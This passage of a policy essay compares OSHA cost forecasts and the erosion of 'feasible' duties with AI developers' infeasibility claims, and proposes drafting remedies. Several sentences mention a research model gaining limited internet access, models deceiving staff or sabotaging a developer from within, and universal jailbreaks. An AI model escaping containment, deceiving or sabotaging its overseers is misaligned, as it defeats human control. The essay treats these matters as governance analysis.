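| About $1 billion | OSHA's consultant | Total compliance costs, including replacement of lost capacity |

The forecast of 2.2 million lost jobs may have been a reasonable estimate of the effects of a shutdown. But the suggestion that the rule would cause a shutdown was mistaken, and the Labor Department disputed it at the time.

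The well-known finding that compliance cost a quarter of the prediction compares actual spending with the consultant's $1 billion estimate. The Cry Wolf Project puts this finding next to the trade association's warning, which can suggest that the association made the estimate. The error is in some ways more worrying because it came from OSHA's own adviser. The consultant had gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and companies, and it submitted its estimate after the hearings, when the public had little chance to challenge it.

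### What cotton dust controls cost

OSHA predicted that the cotton dust standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1981, would cost textile manufacturers $280.3 million a year in 1982 dollars. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the actual cost at $82.8 million a year, or about 30% of the forecast. These are annual figures, so they can't be compared directly with the $656.5 million total that the Court considered.

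OSHA had assumed mills would mostly add enclosures and ventilation to their old machines. Many replaced or rebuilt the machines instead because of foreign competition. The modern equipment was faster, needed fewer workers and produced less dust. OSHA had also overestimated the number of exposed workers. The share of textile workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1%.

The low figure depends partly on how analysts divide the cost of a machine that serves two purposes. If a mill spends $1 million on a machine that reduces dust, but would have spent $900,000 on a new machine anyway, the rule has cost it $100,000. A mill with no other reason to modernise might have to count the whole $1 million. The cotton dust result is therefore good evidence that the industry could bear the rule, but weaker evidence that dust control is cheap in an industry that isn't already replacing its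 equipment.

### Eight rules compared

The Office of Technology Assessment examined eight OSHA rules, five on health and three on safety. For some, it looked at only one of the affected industries.

| Rule and industry | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected |
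| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills modernised |
| Lead in scrap smelters, 1978 | $150 million in capital spending | At most $20 million | Most plants did not comply |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Modestly more | Many hospitals went beyond the rule |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries changed their resins |
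| Grain dust, 1987 | $41.4–68.8 million a year | Unknown | Too little data |
| Power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone used the new option |
| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989 | A net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million | Developers built fewer towers |

In six of these cases, industry representatives had argued that compliance would be unworkable. All of these industries except lead complied without the damage they had predicted.

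OSHA had expected smelters that recycle scrap to clean their air with new technology. This included the Bergsoe process, which had helped persuade the D.C. Circuit to uphold the lead standard, but the only American scrap smelter that used it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. By 1994 most scrap smelters still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre, four times the new one. Lead prices had collapsed, environmental rules had imposed other costs at the same time, and OSHA had enforced the standard leniently. Workers' blood lead levels did fall, partly because of respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene.

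The smelters spent little on meeting OSHA's lead limit because they didn't install most of the controls. Their low spending makes OSHA's cost estimate for lead look like one of its largest overestimates, but it doesn't show whether the limit was affordable.

OSHA's forecast for ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals use to sterilise equipment, was the most accurate of those the researchers could check. OSHA was roughly right about what the main controls would cost each hospital. The total cost was higher than forecast, mainly because many hospitals, worried about health risks and lawsuits, cut exposure well below the limit. For formaldehyde, the foundries that improved their ventilation paid much more than OSHA had predicted, but the total was only half the forecast because most foundries switched to resins that released less of the gas.

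The power press rule let factories use a sensor to start a machine's stroke, provided that an independent organisation certified the equipment. The rule failed because no organisation offered to do this. The risk of being sued outweighed the likely profit. An AI law that requires outside auditors could run into the same problem.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that OSHA correctly judged technological feasibility in seven of the eight cases and economic feasibility in six. It considered both questions unclear for lead, and blamed the power press failure on an outdated economic analysis. Its sample included unusually many costly and controversial rules, which it thought made the favourable results more convincing. That is reasonable, but industries have the most reason to exaggerate when a rule is controversial, so their forecasts for routine rules may be more accurate.

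### Why the forecasts were wrong

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), a larger study, compared predicted with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace rules and found the same tendency to overestimate. The forecast was too high for 12 rules and too low for six. A regulator that halved every cost estimate would therefore make some of them less accurate.

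A cost estimate can prove too high because compliance was less expensive than expected or because some firms didn't comply. Suppose OSHA expects 100 plants each to install a $1 million filter, for a total of $100 million. If somebody invents an equally good filter for $600,000, the total falls to $60 million and every worker gets the expected protection. The total also falls to $60 million if 40 plants ignore the rule, but the workers in those plants don't get that protection.

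Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of a rule's total cost were often too high because the rule reduced pollution or exposure less than expected. Either some firms didn't comply or regulators had misjudged conditions before the rule. Where estimates of the cost per unit of reduction were too high, unexpected innovation seemed to be an important reason, especially under rules that used economic incentives.

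OSHA bases its cost forecasts, like its exposure limits, mostly on familiar controls, even when it knows about better ones. It had discussed low-formaldehyde resins and the modernisation of textile mills before it issued the two rules, but it left both out of its main cost estimates.

It is harder to prove that companies exaggerated deliberately. They have a reason to overstate the cost of a rule they oppose, and regulators depend on them for much of the data. The vinyl chloride manufacturers' retreat from 50 ppm to 10 ppm suggests that their first offer was not the lowest level they could reach. But a wrong forecast may still be honest, because engineers who have never tried to reach 1 ppm may believe it is impossible.

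The average ratio of predicted to actual costs can also mislead. Suppose one rule is predicted to cost $100 million and costs $50 million, while another is predicted to cost $50 million and costs $100 million. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. This looks like a 25% overestimate, although the predicted and actual totals are both $150 million.

### Rules that nobody tested

All these studies cover rules that governments adopted. If a regulator accepts a claim of infeasibility and abandons the rule, nobody has to comply and the claim remains untested. The adopted rules probably had the best evidence that they would work, so their success rate can't show how often the rejected rules would have succeeded, or how many good rules regulators abandoned because of a false claim.

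Three of the stricter limits that OSHA rejected help a little:

- **Cotton dust:** OSHA declined to set a limit of 100 micrograms for yarn manufacturing. Researchers who returned to the mills in the early 1980s found no new technology that would have made it widely achievable, so OSHA was probably right.
- **Ethylene oxide:** NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm, but OSHA chose 1 ppm because nobody could reliably measure much lower levels. NIOSH scientists and others had solved this problem by 1987, three years after OSHA issued the rule.
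- **Grain dust:** OSHA dropped a proposal to make grain elevators clean up dust once it was a sixty-fourth of an inch deep, and chose an eighth of an inch instead. It had studied the stricter level only briefly before political pressure narrowed the options, and nobody knows whether it was feasible.

The ethylene oxide case suggests that a finding of infeasibility should have an expiry date. OSHA's finding was correct in 1984, but the stricter limit was worth reconsidering by 1987.

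### How AI claims compare

AI developers have been making claims of infeasibility for only a few years, and few of these claims are precise enough to check. The table lists four that later events have at least partly tested or may soon test.

| Claim | Date | What followed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving outside evaluators deep access to models is a "red line" | Drafting of the EU Code, before July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessors in late 2026 | Wrong as a claim about the whole industry |
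| Robust marking of AI-generated text is still beyond most tools | 2026 | The EU duty took effect in August, and in December for older systems | Too early to judge |
| The highest level of security is not currently possible | February 2026 | Anthropic kept its existing protections and made stronger ones a recommendation for the industry | Untested |
| A leading developer can't pause alone without falling behind | February 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work | Doubtful for short pauses, untested for long ones |

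Unnamed companies made the first claim, so Anthropic and OpenAI may not have been among them. But these two leading developers have now shown that a company can give outsiders close access and still run its business.

The claim that watermarking text is infeasible concerns only robustness, since developers can already watermark some text. A fair test would measure how many watermarks detectors still find after ordinary editing, and repeat the measurement as tools improve. Counting the companies that say they comply would not be enough.

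Filters that screen dangerous requests are a more encouraging example. Anthropic has run them against chemical and biological weapons misuse since May 2025, even though a developer could argue that they use too much computing power. This shows that one large developer can run them for a narrow set of topics. Doing so might be harder for a small company, or with a filter that covered every kind of misuse. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy. If he is right, a voluntary commitment worked somewhat like a technology-forcing rule.

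### The highest level of security

Karnofsky's claim about security refers to a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 4 would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level adversaries, and Level 5 is a stricter standard. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky considers Level 5 currently impossible. But Anthropic also stopped promising to reach Level 4 on its own, and the impossibility of Level 5 can't justify that.

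His argument about protection against state-backed thieves, by contrast, is mostly about what Anthropic would lose by acting alone, not about what technology can do. He thinks Anthropic could achieve that protection in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Under an OSHA-style test, the question would be whether the frontier developers could reach Level 4 if all of them had to.

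Karnofsky has better support on Level 5, because RAND describes the level as currently unachievable and expects developers to need help from national security agencies. But this doesn't rule out a government and several companies achieving it together later. In the lead case, the court accepted a laboratory process partly because firms had ten years to develop it. AI developers may not have that long, since Anthropic's leaders thought models needing such protection could plausibly arrive within two years.

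The vinyl chloride consultant named an exposure level, an industry and a price, so later researchers could show that the forecast was wrong. Karnofsky named a security level but no cost or date. Anthropic could make his claim testable by publishing which Level 5 measures it can't implement, what each would cost and what would have to change before it could implement them.

### What OpenAI's pause shows

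In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A leading developer can therefore stop its most important technical work for about 11 days and start again. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes every pause impossible.

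An 11-day pause is much weaker evidence about a pause of six months or more, because the harm to the developer may grow faster than the length of the pause. Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of its closest rival. An 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of this lead, but a 180-day pause would put the developer 90 days behind if the rival kept going. Customers who would tolerate a short delay might then switch, and researchers might leave for a company that was still training new models.

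Losses from idle computers also grow with the length of the pause. In a hypothetical case where a pause wastes $20 million of rented computing power a day, 11 days would cost $220 million and 180 days would cost $3.6 billion. A developer could reduce the loss by using the computers to serve customers or do safety research, but it might not find enough useful work for all of them. To judge a real claim that a long pause is infeasible, a regulator would need the developer's contracts, its cash reserves and evidence of how far behind its rivals were.

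OpenAI also chose when to stop, which models to include and when to resume. Its experience can't show how a company would cope with a pause imposed by a regulator, or whether rivals would stop too. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, longer than OpenAI's pause, but that delay was also voluntary and other work continued.

The reason for stopping also matters. OpenAI stopped because of a containment failure, and it now runs its frontier training without live internet access. A developer that stopped because it couldn't tell whether a model was deceiving its staff might have no comparable fix and no way to know how long the pause would last.

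## How qualified duties weaken after adoption and what drafting prevents it

OSHA's rule on workplace noise lost most of its force while its wording stayed the same. Since 1971 the rule has limited noise to an average of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. In a louder workplace, the employer must use "feasible" engineering controls, such as quieter machines or enclosures, or administrative controls, such as moving workers out of noisy areas for part of the day. Under the rule, earplugs and earmuffs are only for the noise that remains, but by the mid-1980s employers could usually rely on them alone.

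### How earplugs replaced quieter machines

In the 1970s OSHA cited employers that had not installed controls they could afford. But in 1976, in a case against the manufacturer Continental Can, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission ruled that deciding whether controls were feasible required weighing their costs against their benefits (OSHA 2010).

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved this reading in *RMI Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1979). Workers at RMI's titanium plant in Ohio ran machines like giant jackhammers, which produced about 107 decibels of noise. Their earmuffs already brought the noise within the limit. OSHA wanted soundproof enclosures, but these would have protected the workers for only three hours of each shift, and the workers would have needed earmuffs for the rest. The judges sent the case back to have the costs and benefits compared. They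 said that benefits to employees should "weigh heavier on the scale" than costs to employers, but they required OSHA to prove that the controls were worth the cost.

The Supreme Court's cotton dust ruling defined "feasible" as "capable of being done", but the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court later still upheld the cost-benefit reading of the noise rule in *Donovan v. Castle & Cooke Foods* (1982). The case concerned a pineapple cannery in Honolulu, where controls would have cost about $700,000, plus $250,000 a year. The judges pointed out that Congress had written "feasible" into section 6(b)(5), which governs toxic materials, but not into section 6(a), which OSHA had used to adopt the noise rule. They also argued that OSHA's test protected workers less because it excused employers that were too poor to pay. This is a fair criticism of feasibility tests, but the cost-benefit test also excused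 employers that could easily pay.

A month later, in *Sun Ship*, the review commission changed its position. It adopted the Supreme Court's definition and held that controls were feasible unless they threatened the employer's long-term profitability and competitiveness. An employer that couldn't afford the controls because it had fallen behind its industry on safety was not excused.

In late 1983, in response to a Ninth Circuit decision that deferred to the commission, OSHA told its inspectors to accept hearing protectors when they were cheaper than controls, unless the noise was extremely high. In July 1984, the commission overruled *Sun Ship*, 19 months after deciding it, and the lead opinion cited OSHA's new policy as one reason to reconsider. The change bypassed the public comment that amending the rule would have required.

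In its 1984 decision *The Sherwin-Williams Company*, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission considered a can factory in Chicago where at least 250 workers were exposed to too much noise. Controls would have cost $1.2 million, plus $200,000 a year, while protective equipment cost about $4,000 a year. Commissioner Buckley found that OSHA had not shown the benefits justified the cost. Chairman Rowland thought the word "feasible" was too vague to enforce, but he joined Buckley so that judges and employers would have one test to follow.

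Commissioner Cleary dissented. He noted that Sherwin-Williams had made a profit of over $28 million in 1975, so the controls would have cost about 2% of that in each of the first three years. He also warned that enclosures would almost never be cheaper than earplugs, and that the decision therefore removed the rule's main requirement.

Cleary was right about the effect, and by 2010 OSHA rarely cited anyone for missing controls. It also admitted that its policy only compared prices and so was not really a cost-benefit test. Such a comparison favours earplugs even if quieter machines would save far more people's hearing. OSHA also did not believe that earplugs worked as well as advertised. In its *Guidelines for Noise Enforcement*, it told inspectors to halve a protector's laboratory rating, since workers seldom get the full benefit.

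In 1991 the Supreme Court weakened the basis of the Ninth Circuit's decision by holding that courts should defer to the Secretary of Labor's reasonable reading of an OSHA standard, not to the commission's. OSHA did not act on this ruling until October 2010, when it proposed to restore the reading "capable of being done". More than 30 industry groups protested, according to the safety trade magazine article *OSHA official explains recent noise policy politics* (ISHN, 2011). Two senators also wrote to the agency.

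OSHA withdrew the proposal on 19 January 2011, two months before the extended comment period was due to end. The U.S. Department of Labor's news release, *OSHA withdraws proposed interpretation on occupational noise*, cited possible costs and the need for more outreach and resources, but did not retract the legal argument. A past president of the National Hearing Conservation Association told ISHN that the "real outcry" should have come 26 years earlier. By 2010 employers had relied on earplugs for a generation, so enforcing the rule's original wording looked like a new burden.

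### The same word in coal mines

American mines have a separate regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Its noise rule, in force since September 2000, also uses the word "feasible", but requires "all feasible" controls. MSHA states that mines can't use hearing protectors in place of these controls. It counts a 3-decibel reduction as significant even if the noise stays above the limit, and publishes a list of controls it considers achievable for particular machines.

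Joy and Middendorf, in *Noise Exposure and Hearing Conservation in U.S. Coal Mines*, analysed 142,735 measurements that inspectors took from 1987 to 2004. Underground noise doses had been rising slowly before the rule, but between 1998 and 2004 the median dose fell from 74% to 50% of the permitted dose underground, and from 49% to 20% at the surface. Use of hearing protectors also increased, so the mines did not have to choose between quieter machines and earplugs.

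The study had no comparison group, and inspectors took 45% more samples per year after the rule, which may have changed the mix of jobs they measured. Noise doses also rose in six underground occupations, most of them on longwall machines, which shear coal from a long face. Even so, the timing suggests that a duty to use feasible controls can reduce noise when the regulator keeps enforcing it. The mine rule's wording probably helped, but OSHA's rule also put controls first, so wording alone can't explain the difference.

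### Five routes of erosion

The noise rule weakened in several ways at once. The table adds two routes that appear more clearly elsewhere.

| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | A court or agency gives the same word a looser meaning | The cost-benefit reading of the noise rule |
| Enforcement policy | Inspectors stop citing some breaches | OSHA's 1983 instructions |
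| Cheaper substitute | Firms may use the fallback first | Earplugs in place of quieter machines |
| Common practice | "Feasible" comes to mean what most firms already do | OSHA's reliance on controls already in use when it sets exposure limits |
| Redefinition | Whoever wrote the duty narrows it just before it applies | Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy |

These routes reinforce one another. *Sun Ship* denied an excuse to employers that lagged behind their industry, but no employer lags if the whole industry relies on earplugs. Common use of a substitute also makes it harder to show that anyone could do better.

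An AI rule could weaken in the same way. Suppose a law requires feasible filters against dangerous requests and allows a developer to review users' conversations afterwards where filters are not enough. Suppose also that filters cost $30 million a year and reviews $1 million. If the regulator starts to accept whichever is cheaper, no developer will need a filter, even though a review may find a dangerous answer only after a criminal has used it.

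### An exclusion eight days before the standard applied

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect models that could, among other dangers, help people make chemical or biological weapons. It originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, skilled employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May, Anthropic activated the standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before establishing that the model required it.

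In its version history, Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a method of defeating all of a model's filters) than through theft. Second, few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. Third, the danger from automated AI research came mainly from models sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

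The point about jailbreaks is a good reason to fix the filters first, but it doesn't show that theft is unimportant. The small number of capable employees is weaker support, because one thief who posts a model online can give everyone an unguarded copy. The argument about sabotage is reasonable for that danger, but a thief could also use a stolen model to speed up a rival's research.

Weakening a duty can be a justified correction when evidence shows that a safeguard doesn't work or that the danger is smaller than people thought. The table applies four checks to version 2.2 and to OSHA's 1983 noise policy.

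| Sign of a justified correction | OSHA's noise policy, 1983 | Anthropic's version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence about the danger | No; OSHA was responding to a court ruling | None cited; the reasons are arguments about existing threats |
| Equal protection by other means | No; OSHA later called protectors less reliable | No replacement named |
| Approval by someone who doesn't benefit | Partly; a court had accepted the looser reading | No; the company's own board approved changes |
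| A decision made before the duty became expensive | No; inspectors had been citing employers for years | No; eight days before activation |

Version 2.2 looks more like erosion than correction on these checks, but the checks can't prove a motive. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and the company could be right that insiders added little risk. The version history doesn't estimate what the excluded protections would have cost or show whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by 22 May. If it could have, the timing matters much less. An outside reviewer with access to the company's security plans could have settled this.

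Anthropic's current policy partly guards against such changes. When the company makes a lasting change to the protections described in a Risk Report, it "should make a strong attempt" to avoid significantly increasing risk. Whether a change significantly increases risk is the right question, but Anthropic itself judges the answer.

### Six drafting remedies

An objective test would have helped the noise rule most. An administrative law judge in the pineapple cannery case complained that employers had to "guess at their peril" which controls were feasible. *Sun Ship*'s financial test removed much of this uncertainty. OSHA's 1% and 10% screen is even more precise, though the half based on profit doesn't fit AI developers that make none.

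Drafters can also set **a minimum standard that applies regardless of cost**. The mine noise rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Permissible exposure level*, prohibits exposing any miner to more than 115 decibels at any time, even with earplugs. HSE's band of intolerable risk works similarly. Such a standard is easy to understand and hard to reinterpret, but it doesn't protect people from dangers just short of the limit. For instance, a miner could still work at 110 decibels if feasible controls couldn't reduce the noise further.

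A residual duty makes a finding of infeasibility less valuable to the firm. If a mine has used all feasible controls and is still too loud, it must keep using them to reduce the noise as far as it can. OSHA's SECALs set a numerical limit for this kind of duty. Without a number, the residual duty usually repeats the word "feasible" and can weaken in the same way as the original duty.

A benchmark set by the best performers prevents an industry's neglect from becoming the standard. The US Clean Air Act uses one for toxic air pollutants. For an industry with at least 30 existing sources, the limit must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12% have achieved. The Environmental Protection Agency can't relax this minimum to reduce costs, though it considers cost when deciding whether to require more. If the best 12 of 100 plants emit 3 units on average, the other 88 must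 generally cut their emissions to 3, even if they now emit 10.

This benchmark would need changes for frontier AI. With six developers, 12% is less than one company. For industries with fewer than 30 sources, the Act uses the best five, which would include almost every developer. An AI law would have to use the best one or two instead. A model's security is also harder to measure than a chimney's emissions. And developers might agree informally not to improve, although a leader could gain by forcing its rivals to catch up.

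**Requiring infeasibility claims to be published and to expire** prevents an old finding from staying in force after technology improves. EU law restricts hazardous substances such as lead in electronics, but exempts uses for which substitution is impracticable. The exemptions last at most five years for most products, and manufacturers must apply to renew them. However, an exemption stays in force until the European Commission decides on the application, so slow decisions have extended some for years past their expiry dates. A better clause would end the exemption on its expiry date unless the regulator had already renewed it.

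An outside decision-maker is essential when a company would otherwise excuse itself from a duty, but the noise rule shows that having one isn't enough. The review commission was independent of OSHA and employers, yet it reversed itself twice. Drafters therefore also need to define the qualifier and specify whose interpretation prevails.

### Rewriting a weak clause

Meta's promise to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" is a good candidate for these remedies. The figures below are only examples.

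| Change | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the attackers and require an independent test | Outsiders can learn whether the protection works | Money for tests; the list may omit a new kind of attacker |
| Replace "commercially practicable" with a cap of 2% of annual spending on AI computing | Meta can't refuse a protection just because it reduces profit | The figure is arbitrary, and Meta may inflate its cost estimates |
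| Always require two people to approve copying a model, and log all access | Some protection survives every claim of infeasibility | Slower research; the measures may become outdated |
| Presume that a protection works if a comparable developer has used it for six months | Common neglect is no excuse | Leaders may hide their methods, and systems differ |
| Publish each claim of infeasibility and let it expire after a year | Someone checks the claim again as technology improves | Paperwork, and possible clues for attackers |
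| Forbid release or training of a more capable model until the protection is in place | Pleading infeasibility no longer saves time | Possibly a very long delay |
| Let an independent assessor decide, and delay any weakening of the clause by 90 days | Meta can't narrow the duty in the week it applies | Mistakes also take longer to correct |

With all these changes, the clause could read:

> Meta will protect each critical model against theft by criminal groups and by any single employee, as shown in an independent test. Whatever the cost, two people must approve any copying of the model, and Meta must log all access. Meta may omit another necessary protection only if no working version exists or the protection would cost more than 2% of Meta's annual spending on AI computing. A protection that a comparable developer has used for six months is presumed to work. Meta must publish each claim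 of infeasibility, giving sensitive details only to an independent assessor, and the claim expires after one year. Until the omitted protection is in place, Meta may not release the model or train a more capable one. The assessor, whom Meta cannot dismiss during a fixed term, decides whether Meta has complied. Any change that weakens this clause takes effect after 90 days and does not apply to existing critical models.

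Suppose Meta spends $50 billion a year on AI computing, so the cap is $1 billion. If the test shows that Meta needs chips that keep a model encrypted while it runs, and these cost $600 million a year, Meta must buy them. If they cost $3 billion, Meta may do without them for a year, but it can't release the model. Under the present clause, Meta could decide that even $600 million was commercially impracticable.

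The 90-day delay would also have postponed version 2.2 until 12 August 2025, so the old insider standard would still have applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. If the company could not meet that standard, it would have had to wait up to 82 days to release the model. That wait would have served no purpose if the exclusion was justified, so the assessor could be allowed to approve urgent corrections sooner.

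The redrafted clause would still be voluntary. Meta could abandon the whole policy after 90 days, and only a contract or a law could prevent that.

### The case against tightening

Strict duties can fail too. Most American scrap smelters did not comply with OSHA's lead limit, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before legislators passed the looser SB 53. In the pineapple cannery case, the review commission also argued that an employer forced to spend heavily on preventing hearing loss would have less money to address deadly hazards. This argument applies better to small firms than to firms that can afford to address both.

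Suppose a strict AI bill would prevent 90% of a harm but has only a 30% chance of becoming law, while a looser bill would prevent 50% and has an 80% chance. The strict bill prevents 27% of the harm on average and the looser one prevents 40%, so a legislator who can promote only one should choose the looser bill. But if the looser bill's duty soon weakens and prevents only 20%, its average falls to 16% and the strict bill is better. Anyone who defends a flexible duty as the realistic option therefore needs to estimate how much of its effect will last.

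Drafters may be able to make a duty more durable without making its main requirement stricter. According to Joy and Middendorf, MSHA considered lowering its noise limit from 90 decibels to 85 but decided this was infeasible because three-quarters of coal mine operators would have needed new controls. It kept the limit at 90 but required operators to use all feasible controls when noise exceeded it, and noise fell. Cleary similarly suggested giving employers in financial difficulty more time to install controls instead of excusing them.

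For AI, expiry dates, published claims and a notice period are probably the easiest remedies to adopt, since they place little burden on a developer unless it wants to weaken its promises. An outside decision-maker and a ban on release will meet more resistance. If legislators can't pass those two at first, the published claims would at least give them evidence for a stricter law later.
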